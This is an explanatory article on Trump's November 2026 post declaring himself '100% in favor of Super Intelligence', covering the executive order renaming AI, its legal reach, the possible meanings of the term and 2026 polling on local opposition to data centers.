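# Trump's November 2026 declaration that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence"

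## What did Trump post on November 6, 2026?

On Friday, November 6, 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, the social network he founded, that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to grow rich from it. His administration calls all artificial intelligence (AI) "Super Intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Trump posted the message three days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and one day after AI stocks fell steeply. There was also a long-running dispute over data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

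### The text

The post has two sentences and a signature, 46 words in all. Trump declared his full support and promised to work with "the many States in the U.S." that "want to become RICH ...". He added, "They are GOLD", and warned that "only foolish leadership will say 'NO' to the riches they bring". *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026), a Daily Beast report, gives the fullest text, including the sign-off, "President DJT".

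Trump wrote of states "having them", which is odd because "Super Intelligence" is singular and the words "data center" don't appear in the post. He announced no order, program or sum of money, set no deadline, named no state, and did not explain what working with a state would involve.

A post could not have done much by itself, because it has no legal force. Officials may take it as a sign of what the president wants, and investors may trade on it. An executive order is a signed, written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must rest on powers that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president. Courts can block an order that goes beyond those powers, and a later president can cancel it. A law must pass both houses of Congress and then get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Laws can bind companies and private citizens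 as well as agencies, they can override state law on the same matter, and federal spending depends on them.

On September 29, Trump had signed the renaming order, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It binds only those agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*. Trump had also signed two orders in 2025, one to speed up federal permits for data centers and one to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026), one of the first reports on the November 6 post, cites both 2025 orders as background. Trump did not mention either order in the post, which left both unchanged.

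### The time

Raw Story, a left-leaning news site, dated the post to Friday, while Porter put it "early Thursday". The web links in Porter's own article prove that Friday is right.

Truth Social bases each post's number on the time it was posted. Dividing the number by 65,536 gives that time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. For the November 28 post in which Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and the Wall Street Journal never used his new term, this calculation gives 2:02 p.m. Eastern, the same time recorded in an archive of his posts.

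The post about Super Intelligence is numbered 117569389226840480, which converts to a posting time of 7:01 a.m. Eastern on Friday, November 6. Porter also quoted a Thursday message in which Trump blamed the stock market's fall on the election. That message's number converts to 6:18 p.m., nearly thirteen hours before the declaration.

News outlets reported the post quickly. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published *Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США* (2026) at 3:33 p.m. Moscow time, or 7:33 a.m. in Washington, and Raw Story followed at 7:38 a.m.

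### What states would be "having"

Companies have stored email, films and bank records in data centers for decades. AI requires more and larger ones because it uses an enormous amount of computation at two stages.

The first is training, in which developers pass huge quantities of text and other data through a model and repeatedly adjust its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability, takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is a reason to put them close together.

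The company still needs chips after training the model, because every answer requires fresh computation. A software agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computation than a short chatbot reply, and a popular service may have millions of people making requests at once.

Those chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the operator must remove with fans, chilled liquid or evaporating water. A modern AI center can use as much power as 100,000 homes, and sometimes much more, according to an estimate by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, cited in The Daily Beast's *Billionaire Trump Gives Jaw-Dropping Lecture to His Own MAGA Base*. Demand for electricity and water and worry about utility bills have fueled opposition in communities around the country, according to International Business Times' *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting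 Data Centers* (2026).

Private companies pay for most of the construction. A few very large companies called hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, pay for and run most big data centers. They use their own profits and, increasingly, borrowed money. Specialist developers own some of the buildings and lease them to a hyperscaler or an AI company. Companies that make AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of the computing they use.

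A state that "has" a data center usually owns none of it, but hopes to gain tax revenue, construction work and some permanent jobs. The company needs land, a connection to the power grid and permits, and state and local authorities have a say in most of these. A governor, a legislature or a county board can therefore delay a project that the president wants, which gives some basis to Trump's complaint about "leadership".

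### The Golden Goose

Trump had been making the same case since the summer. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a temporary moratorium on new data centers so lawmakers could study their effects on communities and energy prices. Trump replied that data centers were "Money Machines for the State in which they are built" and called the taxes and jobs "LIQUID GOLD". He claimed that Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and many other states were seeking the companies New York had turned away. He also wrote that data centers had to pay for their own water and power, and that anything left over would go back to the state and the local community.

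In *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*, a report for the news site Mediaite, Griffing (2026) presented that message alongside a new one from August 31. In the new message, Trump argued that a community could have only one reason to refuse a data center, which was that it wanted "to end up being backwards and poor". Communities that preferred to be rich, with lower taxes and plenty of jobs, should "let Data Reign". He warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." He also wrote that other places would gladly take the projects and that China could hardly believe its luck.

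Christoph (2026), in *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics* for the conservative site RedState, presented the post as a defense of data centers and a warning of economic decline, with China as the rival. Basu (2026), in *Let data reign* for the news site Axios, described a wider campaign by Trump and AI investors to save data centers. Some Republicans had resisted the projects. The Daily Beast reported that in August Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, had backed a one-year moratorium, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had ordered an audit of the projects in his state. Texas had been on Trump's July list of eager states, so Abbott's audit may be one reason Trump gave no list in November, though he has not explained the omission.

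On September 14, Trump again warned Americans not to "kill the golden goose", as part of a broader attack on what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He also dismissed calls for guardrails on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, reported the post for Fortune and noted how far it was from public opinion. The next day, Shephard (2026), in *Trump Forgot How to Do Politics*, similarly complained in the New Republic, a liberal magazine, that Trump was staunchly defending data centers while most of the country strongly disliked them.

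The November post is milder than any of these. China is gone, and so is the threat of poverty. Trump had aimed the August message at communities, and now he addressed states and their leaders. The gold is still there, though, and so is the promise that whoever accepts it will be rich. The main novelty is the name. Where Trump had written "Data Centers" in August, he now wrote "Super Intelligence", a change that he prepared over the weeks in between:

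- August 31: Trump warned communities that refusing data centers would leave them poor.
- September 14: He repeated the "Golden Goose" warning and offered himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).
- September 21: He insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon and backed "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).
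- September 22: He told the United Nations that US documents would use the new name. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that he also vowed to encourage the technology rather than rein it in.
- September 29: He signed the renaming order, which the White House announced the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).
- October 8: He called anyone who still used the term "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", in a short post that De La Garza (2026), in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*, quoted.
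- October 27: He promised to ban the old term "in short order".
- November 3: Republicans lost both houses of Congress.
- November 5: AI stocks fell, and in the evening Trump blamed the Democrats.
- November 6: At 7:01 a.m. he declared himself "100% in favor".

### How the press read it

The post contained little to report, so the first articles differ mostly in the context they added. Raw Story interpreted it as a renewed embrace of AI infrastructure and contrasted it with an August poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a new data center near their home. The article also noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The donation is relevant background, but it cannot show why Trump posted that morning, and he had been praising data centers in similar terms since July.

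Porter linked the post to the election, writing that Trump had "raged" at foolish leaders days after voters rejected his technology policies, and that Democrats in Nevada, Texas and Ohio had won with campaigns that featured opposition to data centers. The timing supports the connection, but "raged" fits the August post better than this one, in which "foolish" is the only insult.

Foreign news agencies kept closer to Trump's wording and had more trouble with it. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune carried a wire report from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, *Trump declares full support for ‘super intelligence’* (2026), which described Trump as urging states to embrace the technology and profit from it, and did not mention data centers. The agency's Turkish report, *ABD Başkanı Trump, "süper zekayı" desteklediğini söyledi*, resolved his stray plural by saying that states would have super intelligence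 "technologies".

RIA Novosti changed the plural to a singular, so in Russian the states grow rich thanks to "it". The agency also wrongly explained "Super Intelligence" as Trump's term for a new stage in AI development, when the renaming order only swaps one name for the other. This mistake matters more than it might seem because the headline's word, *sverkhintellekt*, is also the ordinary Russian word for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A reader in Moscow could easily have concluded that the American president had endorsed building machines far more capable than people. A second headline on the same page uses "AI technologies" instead.

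The celebrity news site RadarOnline focused more on the vocabulary. Previty (2026), in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, paired the post with the October promise to ban "AI" and included a comment from a White House spokesperson, Liz Huston. Huston called the United States the world leader in the field and argued that the official name should convey the technology's "full promise and opportunities". Her comment defended the term but did not indicate what Trump was offering the states.

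## Why did Trump replace the term "AI", and can he ban it?

When Trump declared himself in favor of "Super Intelligence", he had been using the name for less than seven weeks. He said he adopted it because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His critics think he wanted a more attractive label for something that many voters had come to dislike. He can make federal agencies use the new term, and he has ordered them to. But he can't stop Congress, the states, companies or newspapers from writing "AI", and most news organizations still do.

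### Three polls and a speech

On Saturday, September 19, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "artificial intelligence" was an "inaccurate" term. He asked his followers to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Some religious supporters objected that "God is the only Supreme Intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). Trump dropped that option on Sunday and started a new vote between the other two. Trump himself thought "Supreme" was losing because it reminded people of the Supreme Court.

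"Super Intelligence" was on neither ballot but won a third poll, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes against 35% for "Superior Intelligence". That poll almost certainly took place before Trump's speech to the United Nations on September 22, although *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which gave the result, placed it afterwards. *Did "Super Intelligence" Win the Poll* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of news reports published on the evening of the speech, quotes the New Republic as reporting that "super intelligence" had won by 30 percent, which is the gap between 65 and 35. It also quotes the Washington Times as reporting that "super intelligence" had not been an option. That is true of the first ballot, so the two reports were probably describing different polls.

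The voters were followers of Trump's account who chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what Americans in general want to call the technology. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

When Trump announced the name at the UN, he argued that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to *UNGA*, Nwafor's (2026) report for the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. His rejection of international supervision of AI in the same speech got most of the attention. Trump signed an order a week later, but at first reporters were unsure whether he had instructed anyone to change anything. The news sites NOTUS and Axios ran headlines about an order, while the Associated Press reported that it was not clear one existed.

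### What agencies must do

Trump ordered the renaming in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its central clause makes it administration policy that the executive branch "shall use" the new terms and "will not acknowledge" the old ones "in any applicable setting". The whole clause applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), which quotes it in full.

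That condition weakens the order considerably. If someone requests an agency's records on "artificial intelligence" under the Freedom of Information Act, officials can't refuse to acknowledge the phrase, because Congress gave the public the right to request records and a president can't remove it by executive order. Stanciuc took the condition as an admission that the order might not reach very far.

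The order applies to new material. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the change as prospective and lists the documents it does not affect. The last column of this table adds what it would take to change the wording of each kind of text.

| Text | Wording under the order | What a change would take |
|---|---|---|
| New agency letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents | "Super Intelligence" or "SI" | Nothing more; agencies must already do it |
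| Existing federal regulations | Unchanged | A new rule, usually after a period for public comment |
| Existing federal contracts and grants | Unchanged | An amendment to each one |
| Federal laws | Unchanged | An act of Congress |
| State laws | Unchanged | An act of the state's legislature |
| Newspapers, company websites, private speech | Outside the order | The writer's own choice |

Trump cannot change some official names on his own because Congress put them in a statute. For example, Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* shows that federal law provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. An agency can write "SI" in a press release about the committee's work, but the committee keeps its name until Congress changes it.

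The Pentagon's name is a similar case. In September 2025, Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary name for the Department of Defense, and his orders now use it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Congressional Research Service in 2026, still uses "Department of Defense" and mentions the new name only in a parenthesis.

### The 60-day task

For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Kratsios also had to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026), a report for the trade site Auton AI News.

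This could matter more than the change of name because agencies use the legal definition to decide what a program covers. Wiley expects any proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorize AI research and standards work at several agencies. Congress could bring more technologies under those programs by broadening the definition, or remove some by narrowing it. The firm also expects Kratsios to build on his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international structures that could hold back innovation.

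The 60 days ended on Saturday, November 28. The deadline was binding inside the administration, but outsiders would have struggled to enforce it. Executive orders usually end with a clause stating that they give nobody a right to sue the government, as Trump's June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does.

A draft definition also has no legal effect until Congress passes it. Republicans lose their majorities when the new Congress meets in January, so after that a bill to write Trump's term into law would need Democratic votes. The existing definition became law in January 2021 as part of a large defense bill, when Congress overrode Trump's veto for reasons unrelated to the definition.

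### What was wrong with "artificial"?

The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He and three colleagues wanted to spend a summer testing the idea that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy later said he chose the name partly to distinguish the new field from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals.

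"Artificial" can mean fake, as in an artificial flower, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. Trump's complaint depends on the first meaning. "It is not fake. It's actually amazing," he said, in a remark Mills quoted.

The White House made the argument more carefully. According to Stanciuc, it objected in its fact sheet on the order that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. In the order, Trump wrote that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and that they "amplify human ingenuity" and help people do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible.

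This argument has some merit. The Dartmouth group did write about simulating intelligence, and a name from 1955 need not suit the systems of 2026. But "super" is a strange replacement because it describes only the amount or quality of the intelligence, not whether it is real or imitated, or whether it belongs to a machine or a person. The legal definition also covers many modest programs that make predictions or recommendations, and "super" doesn't suit most of them.

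Trump's dislike of the term "AI" was also recent. In February 2019, during his first term, he signed the order that set up the American AI Initiative. The June 2026 order, issued less than four months before the renaming, has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

### Repairing a brand

Many journalists saw the new name as marketing. Politico reported that Trump had signed the order "in an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development", a line that Political Wire reproduced in *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Walker's *Trump Attempts to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an article for the left-wing site Truthout, also connected the name with growing public concern. Mills reported a more practical criticism from Liam Lafferty, the founder of a software company, who argued that the change risked turning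 a problem of governance into a branding exercise and drawing attention away from accountability, privacy and security.

The timing fits this explanation. Trump had spent the late summer scolding communities that didn't want data centers, and five days after his "SICK conspiracy" post he asked his followers for a new name. The options he gave them also fit, since "Superior", "Extreme", "Supreme" and "Super" all express praise or intensity. Someone looking mainly for accuracy might have included a more descriptive term, such as "machine intelligence".

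The administration's defense is fairly close to the critics' account. Huston, the White House spokesperson, wanted a name that conveyed the technology's promise, which is the purpose of a brand name. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the technology deserves to be promoted this way.

Still, nobody has produced a memo or a witness showing that Trump wanted to calm voters. He may have replaced the term simply because he likes renaming things. Stanciuc pointed out that he had already renamed a gulf and a lake, neither of which had a bad public image.

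If he did want to reassure people, he picked an awkward term. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that it already had a meaning. Researchers use it for the machines that frighten many of the people calling for limits on AI.

### The promised ban

After signing the order, Trump turned to people it didn't cover, first with his October 8 post about "THE ENEMY". In an October 27 post quoted by Previty, he asked when The Wall Street Journal would start using his name for the technology. He wrote that the government would "in short order" be "officially BANNING" the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else, due to its inaccuracy".

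Agencies already had to use the new term in everything they wrote from then on, so there seemed to be little left for him to ban in government documents. He could tell them to start revising the regulations, contracts and grants that the order had exempted, though not the statutes, which he had no power to revise, but this would be slow work for little gain.

Trump would run into constitutional limits if he tried to ban the term in "everything else". An executive order doesn't bind newspaper editors or state legislators, and a state that uses "artificial intelligence" in its own laws isn't in conflict with any federal law.

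Even Congress could not pass a general ban on the term "AI" or dictate which word newspapers use for the technology. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press, and the Supreme Court has long held that the government can't compel speech either. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), it ruled that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized.

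Federal employees have much less protection when they are at work. An agency's report is the government's own speech, so the government can choose the words. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. A scientist at a federal laboratory can therefore be disciplined for writing "AI" in an official report, but has a far stronger claim to use the term in a letter to a newspaper.

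Contractors and grant recipients fall between the two. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution. The government could attach conditions to the work it paid for, but could not use the money to control what a group said outside that work. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably insist on "SI" in a report it buys from a consulting firm, but not on the firm's own website.

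The White House can also pressure reporters by controlling their access to the president. In February 2025 it began keeping the Associated Press out of the Oval Office and off Air Force One because the agency still wrote "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump had renamed it the Gulf of America. A federal judge ruled in April 2025 that the White House could not exclude the agency over its choice of words. In June an appeals panel let the White House keep the agency out of the smaller spaces while the case continued. Such pressure falls well short of a ban, but it might still lead a newsroom that depends on access to reconsider its style guide.

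### Who uses the new name

Some agencies began to comply quickly. By October 2, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, had posted a notice that it was "working to update its communications" to include the new term. Wiley expected the term to spread next to guidance documents and requests for bids.

The White House still used the term "AI" on the page where it published its fact sheet about the order. The page's menu listed "Lead the World in AI" first among the president's top priorities and linked to AI.gov.

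The mixed terms may be a nuisance for companies that sell to the government. Wiley warned that federal wording could come to differ from the wording of state laws, international industry standards and companies' own compliance programs. A supplier might have to answer a federal request for "SI" tools while following a state law on "artificial intelligence". As long as the federal definition stays the same, the supplier mostly just has to treat the two terms as synonyms. If Congress defines Super Intelligence differently, the supplier will have to check whether a product that meets one definition also meets the other.

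News organizations have mostly treated "super intelligence" as Trump's term. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026), published in Scientific American, keeps "AI" in its headline and puts the new name in quotation marks. *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The New Indian Express, does the same.

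On November 28, when the 60 days ran out, Trump complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal "never use Super Intelligence (SI)" and "go out of their way" to write "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". Both belong to companies the Murdoch family controls, and Fox News is usually friendly to him. But he no longer sounded ready to ban the old term. "That's OK", he wrote, because the new name would "always win out" over the old one, and he ended with "It's SUPER, not Artificial!"

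The word "never" was a little unfair to Fox. On the day Trump signed the order, its sister channel Fox Business published Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Later in the headline, Fox Business wrote that "tech titans" had signed a "separate SI accord", without putting quotation marks around "SI".

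## What does "Super Intelligence" mean in the post?

Trump seems to have used "Super Intelligence" in two ways in the post. He began with the official meaning, AI of any kind, but when he later wrote of states "having them", he was probably thinking of data centers. Researchers already used the word for a machine far more capable than any human, but little in the post fits that meaning. Trump did not explain his wording, so the case for each reading depends on the post's text and on how he has used the name elsewhere.

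### Machines smarter than people

The idea of superintelligence predates the term. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

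The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that only matches human experts does not qualify, and neither does one that excels in a single field, such as Bostrom's example of a chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else. His definition does not specify how a superintelligence is made, so an enhanced biological brain could in principle qualify too.

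Superintelligence is also a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could equal human reasoning. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a report in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, makes this distinction and describes both as theoretical.

The rest of the post would make little sense if Trump meant superintelligence in this sense. A superintelligent AI would be software, and its owner could serve customers in all fifty states from computers in one of them. It would be odd for "Many States" to each expect several, and no company has been asking governors to accept or refuse one. If he did mean it this way, he declared himself "100% in favor" of machines that outclass people at nearly everything, which would be a startling position for a president.

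Trump also did not compare Super Intelligence with human ability, a comparison central to both Good's and Bostrom's definitions. He added "(SI)", the abbreviation used in his renaming order, whereas researchers more often write "ASI", for artificial superintelligence.

### Ordinary software

Under the renaming order, Super Intelligence takes over the definition of AI that is already in federal law, as Wiley explained. The official text is in govinfo's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, a chapter of the United States Code, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a set of "human-defined objectives". According to the next sentence of the statute, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to:

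- perceive real and virtual environments;
- turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis;
- use the models to formulate options for information or action.

Congress gave no examples, but a bank's credit-scoring system appears to meet every part of the definition. The bank sets the objective, which is to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The system takes in the applicant's income, debts and payment history. It scores the applicant using a statistical model that a computer fitted to the records of thousands of earlier borrowers. The score influences a real environment because the bank uses it to approve the loan, refuse it or charge more interest.

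A video service's recommendation system works in much the same way. The company wants people to keep watching, so the software analyzes what they have watched and lists films they may like.

A lawyer could dispute whether reading a loan application counts as "perceiving" an environment. A simpler program might fall outside the definition. If a bank employee writes a rule that rejects everyone who earns less than $20,000, the computer only applies the rule and builds no model of its own. But the definition sets no minimum level of ability, so a system doesn't have to hold a conversation or come near human intelligence to qualify.

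President Joe Biden used the same definition in his 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which aimed to reduce AI's "substantial risks" and which Trump revoked in January 2025. The "SI" that Trump favors is therefore legally the same thing as the "AI" in Biden's order.

The legal definition would also cover a superintelligent AI that pursued goals people had given it. It would less clearly cover one that chose its own goals, because the statute refers to "human-defined objectives".

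The official meaning fits the opening of the post very well. Trump used the exact name and abbreviation from his own order, and Porter took him to be praising AI in general. It fits the rest badly. Every state already "has" AI in the legal sense, because its banks use AI to score borrowers and its residents watch videos that AI recommends. Saying "NO" could conceivably mean regulating AI, since a legislature can restrict particular uses and Trump had tried to stop states from enforcing such rules. But that reading doesn't explain "having them".

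### "Having them"

The word "them" must refer to something that a state can have several of and that its leaders can welcome or reject. Data centers fit that description. Trump had also been calling data centers gold since July, and had been telling reluctant places that they were throwing money away.

He made a similar argument in an August interview with the Washington news outlet Punchbowl, after Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had paused new data center projects. Trump called the pause a mistake because other communities wanted data centers, and where a community wants one, "a lot of money is going to come into that community". He also thought the business could be "bigger than oil", according to ABC News. In the November post, he applies the argument to states, saying that the willing ones get rich and the others are making a mistake.

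Trump's careless use of pronouns weakens the argument from grammar. In a post attacking a Wall Street Journal story about electricity, he wrote that AI "has far more Electricity than they will ever need". "They" must mean the AI companies, although he had not mentioned any. "Them" in the November post could also mean the companies. This would make little practical difference, since a state that wants the companies' money mostly has to attract their data centers.

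The electricity post also offers some support for the data-center reading. Trump referred there to "Every AI plant being built in the United States", naming the buildings after the technology inside them. Under his new terminology an "AI plant" would become an "SI plant", and he may have dropped the word "plant".

All this is still inferred from grammar and context, and Huston's comment for the White House did not confirm it. Even Raw Story, which focused on data centers, explained "Super Intelligence" only as "a catchall for AI".

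### Trump's other uses of the name

At the United Nations on September 22, Trump began a sentence with "Whoever wins AI" and then corrected himself to "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins". The correction makes it much more likely that he was swapping one name for the other than describing a race to build a machine smarter than people, though the second half could mean that on its own. Roll Call chose the one-word spelling when transcribing his speech, so it isn't evidence of what he meant.

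The day before, he had backed "super intelligence" while dismissing the idea that robots would soon attack people. Raw Story contrasted his remarks with warnings from technology executives that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Trump had therefore heard the fears researchers have about superintelligence, but he treated them as a reason to reassure people about AI, not as a description of what he was promoting.

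Trump was even clearer on November 28, when he complained about Fox News and The Wall Street Journal and called Super Intelligence "a far more accurate name" than artificial intelligence. That only makes sense if both names refer to the same thing.

The White House uses the term in the same way. Its web page about Trump's record, *Lead the World in SI*, replaces "AI" with "SI". The page credits him with attracting more than $2.7 trillion in "tech and SI investment", including $90 billion for SI and energy in Pennsylvania. Companies announced investments on that scale at a summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, and much of the money was for data centers and the power to run them. This comes closer than the other examples to using "SI" to mean data centers, but the page counts them as investments in SI, not as SI itself.

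These examples strongly suggest that Trump usually uses the term in its official meaning. None of them uses "SI" alone to mean a building, so the data-center reading depends mainly on the second half of his first sentence and on his comments about data centers before the renaming. Almost nothing besides the word itself supports the research meaning.

### What he would be committing himself to

The choice of meaning makes a large difference to what Trump promised.

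| If "Super Intelligence" means | Trump supports | He would go back on this by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines far more capable than people | Building them, with no stated condition about control | Backing a ban, or a pause until someone can show how to control them |
| AI of every kind | Developing and using the technology in general | Turning against AI as a whole |
| Data centers | Construction in states that want it | Obstructing a project that a state had welcomed |

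The official meaning commits Trump to the least, despite the "100%". A president can be completely in favor of AI and still forbid a dangerous use of it, just as one who is completely in favor of aviation can still ground an unsafe aircraft.

Support for data centers is more specific, because a governor can ask for help with a particular project and see whether the project gets it. But that support doesn't determine what companies may use the computers for. A company could use a new data center to recommend films, or to train a frontier model as a step toward superintelligence. Trump could therefore make superintelligence easier to build without meaning to endorse it.

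### The same word in a bill

The official name for AI now differs from an established research term by only a space and two capital letters. Croxton (2026) raised this problem within hours of the UN speech in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the military news site Defense One, calling the new name "an existing term of art". Even the summary of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an article for privacy professionals, drops the space, describing the renaming order as replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

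The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence", by which they meant AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. In its report on the bill, Roll Call also wrote that Trump would call AI "superintelligence". The article therefore uses the same word for two different things, which can mislead readers.

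Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. But someone who knew only Trump's meaning of "Super Intelligence" could conclude that Casar and Sanders wanted to outlaw all AI, including the software that scores loan applications.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Six weeks later The Express Tribune ran the headline "Trump declares full support for ‘super intelligence’". To a reader who remembered the bill, this would look like the president's reply to it. Trump may well oppose the bill, given how he talks about limits on AI, but his post is poor evidence of that, because a person can be entirely in favor of AI and data centers and still want to ban machines that far exceed human abilities.

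## Why had data centers become an issue in the 2026 election?

Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, Americans went from evenly split on having a data center nearby to heavily opposed. Candidates in both parties noticed, and on November 3 opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But few voters chose their member of Congress mainly because of AI. In the big surveys of people who voted, the economy was the top issue, after a war with Iran had made fuel much more expensive.

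### From an even split to three-quarters against

Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, commissioned several polls on data centers from the same pollster. In August 2025, 43% of Americans would have supported a data center near where they live and 42% would have opposed one, according to Pluribus News (2026). By May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%. In August 2026, opposition was 75%. The "33-point swing" that many reports mentioned is the rise in opposition from 42% to 75%.

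For the August poll, Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters, whom it reached by text message from August 8 to 13, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). More than six in ten strongly opposed having a data center near their home. TechRadar (2026) reported that strong support had dropped from 13% to 4% in a year.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a similar trend among 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19. It found that 61% opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Opposition was 69% among Democrats, 54% among Republicans and 53% among independents. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70%, although young people usually welcome new technology more than older people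 do.

Other pollsters also found more opponents than supporters, but by very different margins. In March, Gallup found more resistance to data centers than to nuclear power plants, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). A Politico poll discussed in Electoral-vote.com's *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026) found much weaker opposition, as did a survey of 2,007 adults by ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally favors new technology. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported that a data center was still the least popular of the ten kinds of development in the ITIF survey.

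| Poll | Date in 2026 | Where the data center would be | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in the Washington Examiner | March | In their area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Heatmap, in Pluribus News | May | Near where they live | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | In their area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Politico, in *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* | July | Within three miles of home | 41% | 24% | 63% |
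| ITIF | August | In their community | 46% | 26% | 64% |

Some of the variation between the polls comes from people who took neither side. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed new data centers, while nearly everyone in the Gallup poll took a side. Among respondents who did take a side, opposition is highest in the Annenberg poll. It remains lower in the Politico and ITIF polls, but Politico's results have moved in the same direction as the others since January, when its respondents favored a nearby data center by 37% to 28%.

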